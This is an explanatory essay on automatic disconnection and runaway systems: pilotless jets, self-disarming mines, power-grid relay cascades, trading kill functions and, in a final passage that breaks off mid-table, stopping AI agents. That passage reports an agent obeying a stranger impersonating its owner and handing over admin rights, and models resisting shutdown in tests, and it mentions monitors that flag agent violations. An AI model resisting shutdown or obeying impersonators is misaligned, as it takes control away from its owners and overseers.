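On 4 July 1989, a Soviet MiG-23 fighter took off at 9:14 a.m. from Bagicz, a base on Poland's Baltic coast, according to *Mikojan and Guriewicz MiG-23 from Bagicz. 1989*. The pilot, a colonel, soon ejected. MiGFlug's *The Ghost MiG That Crossed Europe Alone* (a company blog, so a weak source) reports that the afterburner, which adds thrust at take-off, cut out at about 150 metres. The colonel saw smoke and believed the engine had failed, but the jet kept flying.

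The MiG crossed East Germany, West Germany and the Netherlands and crashed into a house in Belgium more than an hour later, killing the owners' son. Deseret News' *USSR to pay MiG damages* gives his age as 19 and the length of the flight as 625 miles (about 1,000 kilometres), while MiGFlug gives 18 and about 900 kilometres.

The American case began on 17 September 2023, as a Marine Corps F-35B approached Charleston, South Carolina, in cloud and heavy rain. The times below come from the Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap* (2024).

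| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:31:02 p.m. | The jet finishes changing to the mode it uses for slow and vertical landings |
| 1:32:05 | An electrical fault disables both main radios and the landing guidance |
| 1:32:26 | The pilot, who has given up on landing, raises the wheels |
| 1:32:46 | He ejects at 1,746 feet and 243 knots |
| 1:32:51 | The jet finishes changing back to normal flight |
| 1:38:26 | Charleston's controllers lose it on radar |
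| About 1:44 | It crashes in a forest 64 nautical miles (119 km) away |

The displays in the pilot's helmet and on the main cockpit screen probably failed at least three times. He could not see the ground or the horizon and did not know which instruments to trust. He thought the jet was not responding to his command to change back to normal flight, but it was already changing back and needed five more seconds to finish.

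The F-35B's flight manual defines an aircraft as out of control when it "fails to respond properly to pilot inputs", and requires the pilot to eject if this happens below 6,000 feet. The investigators concluded that the pilot had applied an appropriate procedure to the emergency he perceived, but that his decision to eject was "ultimately inappropriate" because the jet was flyable and the standby instruments were accurate. In the commentary *Case Study F-35 16-9591*, Albright (2025), a pilot, finds these conclusions contradictory. They are compatible if the investigators based the first on what the pilot believed and the second on what the jet was doing.

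The investigators also blamed the manual's overly broad definition. They recommended limiting it to aircraft that fail to respond in pitch, roll or yaw, which would exclude a slow change of landing mode. Albright compares the situation to moving the flap lever in an ordinary aircraft and seeing nothing happen, which few pilots would call a loss of control.

### Why the jets kept flying

An aircraft is *trimmed* when the forces on it balance, so it roughly holds its attitude with nobody touching the stick. The F-35's flight computers maintain that balance by constantly adjusting the control surfaces, and they kept working after the pilot ejected.

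After its pilot ejected, the F-35B climbed in a shallow left turn to 9,329 feet while its attitude slowly drifted. After about 11 minutes, it rolled into a shallow descending turn to the right and hit the trees. Investigators found that nothing was holding the jet to a chosen height or heading, as an autopilot would, though Marine Corps Times' *Marine pilot loses command after ejecting from F-35B that kept flying* (2024) describes it as flying on autopilot.

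Less is known about the MiG. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported two days after the crash that it had kept flying "apparently on automatic pilot", and MiGFlug says it crashed when it ran out of fuel.

The longer a pilotless aircraft stays up, the more places it can hit. The F-35B covered about 10 kilometres a minute. Yet the extra flight may have saved lives. The pilot parachuted into the back garden of a house near the airport, and if the jet had really been out of control at 1,746 feet, it would probably have crashed within a few kilometres of there. Instead it came down among forest, cotton and soybeans. The crash injured nobody on the ground (Graham, *2nd Marine Aircraft Wing releases command investigation into F-35B Lightning II mishap*, 2024), but the clean-up took 17 days and removed over 2,100 tons of soil and debris. Nobody chose the crash site in either case, so it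 was largely luck that this crash killed nobody and the other killed one person.

NATO had a chance to shoot down the MiG in 1989. According to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1989*, two American F-15s intercepted it over West Germany and escorted it under orders not to attack. Officials later said that the MiG was not on an attacking mission and had been in no danger of crashing on an urban area, although it passed near Eindhoven and Antwerp. Their explanation did not address the risk to the villages between cities. Shooting the jet down over open fields might have saved the man in the house, though the F-15 pilots could not have known where it would run out of fuel.

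People under the two flight paths had no warning. The Soviet defence minister said that Warsaw Pact forces had failed to detect the MiG, and Belgium's foreign minister complained that Moscow had not alerted the West. The F-35B was hard to track because its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, had failed and its shape is meant to hide it from radar. Searchers took 27 hours to find the wreck.

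### What pilots learn about where to eject

If the aircraft is still controllable, a pilot should steer it towards an area with as few people as possible before ejecting, according to the U.S. Navy training text *Operational and Ejection Emergency Procedures*. Some bases choose the area in advance. The U.S. Navy's *Course Rules* gives student pilots a controlled ejection area inside restricted airspace, with a heading of 270 degrees and a height of 10,000 feet. Pilots also use this airspace to drop fuel tanks. Eglin Air Force Base's *Air Operations* (2020) also includes procedures for a controlled bailout.

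The lower the aircraft, the less choice the pilot has. CNATRA, the US Navy's flight training command, tells crews of the T-45 training jet to eject by 10,000 feet if the jet is out of control, and no lower than 2,000 feet if it is under control. The F-35B pilot believed his aircraft was out of control, and he was more than 4,000 feet below its limit for ejecting in that condition, so under the manual he had no time to look for an empty field.

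Steering away from houses can delay an ejection until it is too late. In a 2007 review of Japanese ejections, Nakamura attributed 37.5% of the deaths to a late decision, and safety researchers have listed avoiding populated areas among the reasons for delay. Miles (2015), in *Factors associated with delayed ejection in mishaps between 1993 and 2013*, found that crew members with more than 1,500 flight hours were more likely to delay. Miles suggests complacency and overconfidence as reasons, but the same statistics could also reflect a determination to save the aircraft or the people below.

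The Aviationist's *How 41 Seconds Changed the Life of a Marine F-35B Pilot* (2025) quotes the pilot, Colonel Charles Del Pizzo, as saying "My biggest fear was that I'd hurt someone". The investigators recommended no punishment, but the head of the Marine Corps removed him from command of a test squadron after reading their report. A pilot who knows about that decision may wait longer before ejecting. Waiting protects people on the ground if the pilot can recover the aircraft, but may kill the pilot if not. Albright reports that many single-seat pilots prefer the rule "when in doubt, get out" and can name colleagues who died because they hesitated for a second.

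### The argument over remote weapons

An ejection seat removes the pilot during an emergency, whereas a remotely piloted drone never puts the pilot in danger. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser argues that armies have a duty to use remote weapons when they can. He starts from the principle that a commander who gives a soldier a worthwhile task should not expose the soldier to a risk of death that does not help accomplish it. If a robot can defuse a roadside bomb as well as a person can, it is therefore wrong to send the person. Likewise, if a drone can carry out a justified strike as well as a crewed aircraft, the air force should use the drone.

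The duty applies only if the strike is just and the drone distinguishes fighters from civilians at least as well as the alternative. Strawser accepts that the duty lapses if remote control makes an unjust killing more likely. His argument therefore doesn't justify moving risk from soldiers to civilians, but a commander can't use it to determine whether a particular weapon does so.

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, had raised a deeper objection in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Kahn argues that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who are personally innocent because each side puts the other in danger. If one side runs no risk, this justification disappears, and that side should meet the standards of policing, which require much more care about whom it harms. He also worries that an enemy who can't reach the soldiers will instead attack the civilians they are supposed to defend.

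The sociologist Martin Shaw is more concerned with civilians living near the targets. In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), he describes "risk-transfer war", in which Western governments rely on air power and local allies because they fear that dead soldiers will hurt them politically. Shaw criticizes these governments for accepting repeated accidental killings of civilians to keep their own troops alive, though he does not accuse them of wanting those deaths.

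Defenders of remote weapons can reasonably reply to Kahn's point about mutual risk that artillery crews and snipers have long killed people who could not shoot back, and that few people think this alone makes the killing wrong. Kahn's supporters can answer that such attacks are moments in a war in which both sides face danger, while in a drone campaign one side may face no danger at any point. Even so, it is hard to see why a lawful target would gain protection merely because the attacker is safe.

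The reply to Shaw is that an operator who is not in danger can wait before firing. A soldier under fire may have to shoot before knowing who is in a building, while a drone crew can watch it for hours and cancel the strike. Whether the crew does so depends on its orders, and a commander can still demand a quick strike to protect troops elsewhere.

Philosophers disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians on the other side. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state may put its soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same care around enemy civilians as they would around their own. Under their rule, a remote strike is acceptable only if the army would still order it with its own citizens living nearby. Kasher and Yadlin's position fits an employer's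 special obligations to its workers, but bystanders never agreed to that arrangement and don't benefit from it.

### Evidence on civilian deaths

Neither the moral argument nor the available figures establish whether remote weapons kill more civilians. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO lost nobody in combat, and its pilots generally flew above 15,000 feet to avoid ground fire. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. Some of these deaths may have resulted from the altitude, but others resulted from the choice of targets, and the count does not show how many people would have died if the pilots had flown lower.

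Using classified US records, the researcher Larry Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. This counts against the idea that drones are automatically more precise, but it doesn't show that remoteness caused the difference. Drone crews may have attacked different kinds of targets, and in 2013 Lewis and Sarah Holewinski pointed to inadequate training as a likely reason.

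Even the number of civilians killed is uncertain. The US government reported in 2016 that 473 strikes outside its main war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians over seven years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimated between 380 and 801. The two may have classified the same dead men differently, and neither could investigate most sites in person.

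A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can also kill more in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would order either 20 strikes by crewed aircraft, each killing 0.3 civilians on average, or 100 drone strikes, each killing 0.1. The drones would kill a third as many civilians per strike, but ten in total instead of six. A fair comparison therefore has to include the strikes that a government would not have ordered if its own pilots had been at risk.

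In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US drone crew killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after mistaking an aid worker's car for a bomber's. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members, and commanders feared another. The strike was meant to protect troops who were in danger, although the drone's crew was not. An Air Force review attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication. The strike clearly shifted danger from soldiers to civilians, and it would have been just as wrong if a pilot had been in the aircraft.

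### Ending an engagement outside its limits

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, sets conditions for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Developers must test whether an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon completes its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

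Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack radar stations inside a ten-kilometre square within the next 30 minutes. If the drone finds no target in that time, it may send the operator a request for an extension. If an enemy is jamming the link, the request can't get through, so the drone has to abort the attack.

Giving up the attack protects people outside the square from a deliberate strike, but the drone still carries a warhead and will eventually run out of fuel. Like the designers of a flight termination system, its designers have to decide whether it should fly home, crash in an empty area or blow itself up. The rule gives no special protection to civilians inside the square, who depend on the law of war, the commander's judgement and how well the software recognises a radar station.

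The directive does not apply to mines, although they also detonate without a human decision at the time. A mine has no way to get an operator's approval to stay active longer, so its limits have to be built into the fuse and the battery.

### How mines disarm themselves

Soldiers lay mines to hold ground without standing on it, but an ordinary mine may stay dangerous for decades after the soldiers leave. To limit this danger, Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires two mechanisms in many anti-personnel mines.

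*Self-destruction* blows up a mine after a set time. *Self-deactivation* disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out. A typical American mine scattered by aircraft or artillery has a battery that starts at launch, and the mine arms itself shortly after landing. A timer then detonates it after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the setting. If the timer fails, the battery eventually goes flat and the electric fuse can no longer fire.

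The protocol sets these limits:

| Condition of the mine | Greatest share allowed | Out of 10,000 activated mines |
|---|---|---|
| Has failed to self-destruct within 30 days | 10% | 1,000 |
| Can still function as a mine after 120 days | 0.1% | 10 |

The backup must therefore disable at least 990 of 1,000 mines that failed to explode, or 99%. This is easier than it sounds for a battery-powered mine, because the dead battery that disables it may also be why it didn't explode.

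The limits cover anti-personnel mines that soldiers scatter from a distance, and those they lay by hand outside a fenced, marked and guarded area. For anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance, the protocol requires such mechanisms only as far as feasible. The limits also apply only to activated mines, so they exclude a mine that lands badly and never arms, even though a farmer who finds it can't tell that it is unarmed.

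### Reliability in tests and on the battlefield

Self-destructing mines have performed worse on the battlefield than in tests. US officials have cited tests of tens of thousands of mines in which none stayed active beyond its battery's life. A 2002 US General Accounting Office (GAO) audit examined the roughly 118,000 self-destructing mines US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Department claimed that only 1 in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which would have left about 12. A contractor clearing a single sector of Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

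That is about 165 times the expected number, even if no other sector contained any, but only 1.7% of the mines used, well below the 10% that the protocol later allowed. The count can't establish the true failure rate, because it covers one sector and may include mines that never armed. It also doesn't distinguish mines that could still explode when stepped on from those that couldn't.

The M85, a small bomblet that Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006, showed a similar gap between test and field results. Its self-destruct device works differently from a mine's but has the same purpose. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern estimated that about 10% of the M85s fired into Lebanon had failed to explode, compared with around 1% in tests. Testers usually fire munitions in good condition onto suitable ground, whereas munitions used in war may have spent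 years in storage and may land in soft soil, in trees or on top of one another.

### Why a deactivated mine is still a burden

A mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive, which could be set off by a fire or by a child trying to take the mine apart. It looks the same as a live mine, so clearance workers have to treat every mine as live.

Suppose soldiers scatter 10,000 mines over one square kilometre and the mines only just meet the protocol's limits. After 120 days, a one-hectare field would contain ten unexploded mines on average, with about a 1 in 10 chance that at least one still worked. The two mechanisms would have cut the number of working mines a thousandfold, making the field much safer to cross, but ploughing it would still be reckless, so a farmer would lose the use of the land until someone cleared it.

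Self-destruction can also hurt people directly. A mine gives no warning before it explodes, so families who return home as soon as the fighting moves on may be nearby when the timer runs out. A shorter timer reduces this danger, but an army that still needs the minefield then has to lay more mines.

### Countries leaving the mine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that disarm themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country that withdraws during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

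The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2022 President Biden restricted American use of anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea, but in November 2024 he approved supplying Ukraine with mines that disarm themselves. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had revoked the 2022 restriction and ordered officials to write a new policy.

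The five countries that left the ban still belong to Amended Protocol II, which lets them lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand along a border if they fence, mark and guard the area and clear it before abandoning it. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from those duties if it can no longer carry them out. Civilians could then be left near unfenced, unguarded mines that stay dangerous indefinitely.

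## Automatic disconnection in power grids and financial markets

A power station that shuts itself off can leave people hundreds of kilometres away without electricity. Those people chose to use the grid, but they have no control over the power stations and data centres connected to it, so they are bystanders when one of these disconnects to protect itself. Automated trading firms can similarly harm other investors by withdrawing from a market.

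### How a relay trips a machine

A *protective relay* measures the voltage, current or frequency at one point in a network. If a reading stays beyond a preset limit for longer than a preset delay, the relay *trips*, opening a circuit breaker that disconnects the equipment behind it. This can save a transformer whose insulation would break down at high voltage, or the electronics in a solar plant. The relay's settings normally don't account for how many other machines are tripping at the same time.

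A trip can raise the voltage for everyone else on the grid. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains this through *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. By convention, coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A transmission line produces a fairly constant amount, but it also consumes an amount that rises with the square of the current.

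Suppose a line produces 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and consumes 90 when fully loaded. If a power station trips and the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter, or 22.5 megavars. The line goes from absorbing 30 megavars from the grid to adding 37.5, so the voltage rises. If the power station was also absorbing reactive power, the grid loses that absorption too.

Whether one trip leads to another depends on how much it raises the voltage and how close the other relays are to their limits. For example, ten plants might be set to trip at 430 kilovolts, 431, 432 and so on. If the voltage reaches 430 kilovolts and each trip raises it by half a kilovolt, only the first plant disconnects, but if each trip raises it by 1.5 kilovolts, all ten do.

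### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A cascade of this kind cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, for up to 16 hours in some regions, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It stopped trains and knocked out traffic signals and telephones. The official investigation panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators and was led by experts from two unaffected operators, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

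Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70% of Spain's generation at midday. Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, first within Iberia and then between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting ten lines and cutting exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on individual lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors, the large coils that hold the voltage down, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

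The voltage climbed quickly from 12:32. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more. For the trips that followed, the times and losses below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and the voltages come from Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*.

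| Time | What tripped | Generation lost | Last voltage reading on the 400 kV grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving wind and solar plants near Granada | 355 MW | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants connected to two substations in Badajoz | 727 MW | 430 to 434 kV |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW | Varied by site |

By 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic schemes disconnected customers to balance supply and demand, as designed, but could not stop the collapse. Their designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not excess voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

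The alternating-current lines to France tripped at 12:33:21, and this disconnection worked well for the people on the other side. A small area of France near the border lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe suffered no significant disturbance.

### Which trips met the rules

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV. Power plants had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The Granada transformer tripped when the grid was about 17 kV below the lower limit. This looks premature, but the grid voltage alone can't confirm it, because a relay on the plant's side of a transformer may measure a different voltage. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that some relays measured voltage away from the plant's grid connection point.

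The Badajoz plants were much closer to the 435 kV limit. The last control-room reading was 434 kV, but these readings can be several seconds old and the voltage was rising fast, so the plants may have tripped just below the limit or just above it.

The third group of trips is the least clear. According to Modern Power Systems, the panel did not know what had caused most of them when it published its factual report in October 2025. Investigators had struggled to get good data from several Spanish generating and distribution companies. The final report established that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants had limits set too low, and others tripped with no delay to let a brief spike pass. The panel's briefing doesn't separate lawful trips from unlawful ones, and assigning liability was not the panel's job.

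Stricter compliance might not have been enough. An older plant could lawfully disconnect at 435 kV, which was also the grid's legal upper limit, so there was no margin between the two. Portugal's grid had an upper limit of 420 kV.

The panel named no single cause, but its simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some of that capacity in Spain was idle. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. Several conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage absorbed less reactive power than required. The regulations set no standard for how quickly these stations should respond and no financial penalty for falling short.

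Enlit quotes the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, as saying that it "did not fail". Red Eléctrica (2025) called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". The operator has an obvious interest in directing attention to the power plants, although the panel's findings on protection settings partly support its account. Plants in Spain had been tripping on high voltage before that day. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, treats those earlier trips as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control, although an owner who looked only at the plant would have seen a relay working correctly.

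Bialek's explanation is that Spain expanded wind and solar power without adapting how it ran the grid, whereas some commentators blamed renewable energy in general. Inverters, the electronics that connect wind and solar plants to the grid, can control voltage, and Britain and Portugal already use them to do so.

### Data centres leaving the grid in Virginia

Large electricity users can also cause a disturbance by disconnecting. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. The line's controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds, according to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory grid standards.

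During each fault, the local voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres in the area switched to their backup supplies, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid without the utility disconnecting any of it.

Most data centres switch to batteries during a brief voltage dip and return to the grid almost at once. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. In Virginia, three dips lasting 166 milliseconds in total occurred over 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off it for hours.

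Disconnecting after three voltage dips makes sense for a single building, since repeated dips may mean that a worse problem is coming and the owner can't tell from inside the building whether it is. The rule works badly when many buildings on the same lines use it, because the same three dips disconnect them all at once.

Nobody else lost power that evening. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 107% of normal before operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors. NERC was concerned that grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for the sudden loss of customers on this scale.

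A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, a line failed in northern Virginia and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid. The voltage then rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand across PJM's territory fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. As in the Iberian cascade, the first disconnections caused the disturbance that triggered the later ones. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

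Power Magazine notes that a data centre's own log would not record the grid's difficulties as a problem. The computers kept running, so to the owner the backup system had worked perfectly.

### Rules for staying connected

*Ride-through* rules require equipment to stay connected during a disturbance. They usually specify how long it must stay connected at each of several voltages, with shorter times for deeper dips. For example, a rule might require a plant to stay connected through 0.15 seconds of near-zero voltage, but allow it to trip if the voltage remains below 85% of normal for several seconds. These limits give other relays time to isolate the fault.

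Owners object that staying connected could damage their equipment. The objection is strongest for high voltage, which can destroy electronics in a fraction of a second. A wrecked power plant also cannot help restore supply. Owners would pay for any damage, while other people would get most of the benefit. A fair rule therefore has to stay within what the equipment can withstand, and the grid operator has to keep normal voltages well below that level. Spain's overlapping limits did not meet this second condition.

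Data-centre owners have a weaker case against a rule on reconnecting. Their batteries can protect the computers during the dip, so the hours they stay disconnected afterwards hurt the grid most. Automatic reconnection would help, but it has to be gradual, because NERC warns that the uncontrolled return of a large block of demand could cause another disturbance.

Rules for generators are more developed than those for large users. European wind and solar plants already have to ride through low voltage, although Bialek notes that high voltage has attracted much less research. The Iberian panel's voluntary recommendations include high-voltage ride-through for small solar installations, after data from manufacturers showed rooftop systems tripping as the voltage rose. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved PRC-029-1, a ride-through standard for wind, solar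 and battery plants, in July 2025. It allows limited exemptions for existing plants whose hardware can't comply, which addresses the owners' objection but leaves some sensitive machines on the grid.

Data centres and cryptocurrency mines have no equivalent duty under NERC's standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards for them by the end of the year. That set will not include ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. NERC (2026) has also reviewed cases in which cryptocurrency mines cut their demand during faults that relays cleared normally.

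### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading firms have a safeguard similar to a protective relay. Their software stops trading if prices move too far or the data look wrong, so that the firm doesn't lose money on orders it no longer trusts. Other investors rely on these firms as buyers when they want to sell.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This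 raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

Trading in individual shares had no such pause. As prices fell, many firms' systems stopped automatically while staff checked what was happening. Some firms worried that their data were faulty, and others that exchanges would later cancel their trades and leave them with lopsided positions. Some returned with lower offers, and some withdrew completely. Dealers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending them to exchanges, where few buyers were left.

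Some sell orders were then filled by *stub quotes*, offers to buy at a price such as one cent. Dealers posted these because they were required to quote a price, and never expected anyone to accept them. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent or less and others for $100,000.

Exchanges cancelled only trades made at prices more than 60% away from the earlier price. Someone who sold shares previously worth $4,000 at 55% below that price received $1,800 and had to accept the loss, even if the price recovered within minutes.

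The regulators gave the large sale a major role in the crash, which the futures exchange disputed at the time. Their account also came out before US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later admitted placing orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash, to mislead other traders. The cause of the first fall is therefore less certain than the effect of the withdrawals. Each firm had a sensible reason to pause, but the investors whose orders reached the stub quotes could not have known that the buyers had gone.

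### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

An automated system can do as much damage by failing to stop as by stopping. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, mistakenly installed new software on only seven of its eight order-handling servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders reaching the eighth server activated an old program, which kept sending new orders because it no longer detected that earlier ones had been filled.

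According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm received 97 automated emails pointing to an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to malfunction as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. Knight bore most of the losses, but its trades also moved the prices of dozens of shares by more than 5%, so other investors traded at distorted prices. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls and found that staff had no written procedures for such an emergency.

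### Kill functions and market halts

European rules now require the control that Knight needed. Under RTS 6, a technical standard that has applied since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling them all.

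| | Kill function | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what triggers it | The firm | An exchange's rules, when prices move past a limit |
| What stops | The firm's unfilled orders | Trading by everyone |
| Whom it mainly protects | The firm, and anyone its faulty orders would mislead | Investors who would otherwise trade at absurd prices |
| Whom it may hurt | Investors who were relying on the firm to buy or sell | Investors who urgently need to trade |

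A kill function doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought. If many firms cancel their orders at once, they can recreate the conditions of May 2010, even though each has complied with the rule.

A market-wide halt avoids that problem because no orders can be filled while the buyers are away. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first limit stopped trading four times in March 2020. Knight's orders would not have triggered a halt, because it was buying nearly as much as it was selling and so had little effect on the overall index. Limits on individual shares, introduced after the 2010 crash, are better suited to that kind of error.

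Trading halts can also spread disruption. On 24 August 2015, price limits on individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in the United States, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading, so they were less willing to buy it. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had twice ended trading early. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, though prices might have fallen sharply even without the halt.

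A duty to keep quoting prices is the closest market equivalent to ride-through. US regulators banned stub quotes in late 2010, so dealers with a duty to quote must now stay within a set distance of the best available price. In the European Union, firms that use algorithms to make markets must agree to quote for at least half of an exchange's trading hours. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including volatility extreme enough to trigger halts in most securities in a market segment. This exemption is reasonable because a firm forced to keep buying through a crash could go bankrupt and leave its trading partners unpaid, but it also means that other investors can lose their buyers when they most need them.

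## Stopping AI agents and withdrawing AI models

A kill function cancels a trading firm's unfilled orders but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought. A similar problem can arise with an *AI agent*, which is an AI model that a company has connected to tools and accounts so it can change records or place orders as well as write text. Whoever stops an agent partway through a job has to deal with the work it has already done, which may affect people who have never heard of the agent.

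### Where to stop an agent

The model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. An ordinary program reads the request and carries it out using *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts. Perez points out that people can therefore stop the program by conventional means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

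| Where to stop the agent | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model service | The company that provides the model | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The controlling program | The organisation using the agent, or its cloud company | Tasks already scheduled in other systems, or a copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The credentials | Whoever issued them | Work through any other account the agent can use |
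| A connected service, such as a bank | The owner of that service | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

If an agent is emptying one bank account, the bank can block the agent without disturbing anyone else. A provider can stop thousands of agents misdirected by a faulty model all at once by withdrawing the model, but everyone else who relies on it loses it too.

Perez also counts the processors and the power supply as stopping points. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has done elsewhere. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. These would stop without a command, but a missed renewal could cut off every service running on them.

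Anyone can press an escalator's stop button, but an AI system has to check who is giving a stop command, because a stranger who can stop an agent may also be able to take control of it. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop should also rely on controls the agent can't change.

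Early warning could give an operator time to finish or reverse work in progress before stopping an agent. In a 2026 experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori, which Perez cites, a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. False alarms, however, could interrupt tasks that people need.

### A medicine order stopped halfway

Suppose a doctor decides to switch a hospital patient from one blood thinner to another, and an agent handles the paperwork. The agent has to cancel the old order in the ward's system, then place the new one in the pharmacy's system.

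The agent cancels the patient's old blood thinner order at 5:58 p.m. A minute later, before the agent places the new order, the hospital's security team revokes its credentials because the agent has been altering other records. The ward's list shows no blood thinner due and the pharmacy has no new order, so neither system shows an error. The patient misses the 8 p.m. dose, and the risk of a clot rises until somebody notices. The patient did not choose to use the agent, and the security team may not know the patient is affected.

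Stopping the model service instead might not have prevented the new order if the model had already issued the instruction. Revoking the credentials blocks that instruction but also prevents the agent from restoring the old order.

An orderly stop first prevents the agent from starting new jobs, then deals with those in progress. The hospital has three ways to close this job.

| Action | What the patient gets | When it could be harmful |
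|---|---|---|
| Finish the change | The new medicine | The agent has chosen the wrong drug or dose |
| Reverse the change | The old medicine | The doctor stopped it because the patient was bleeding |
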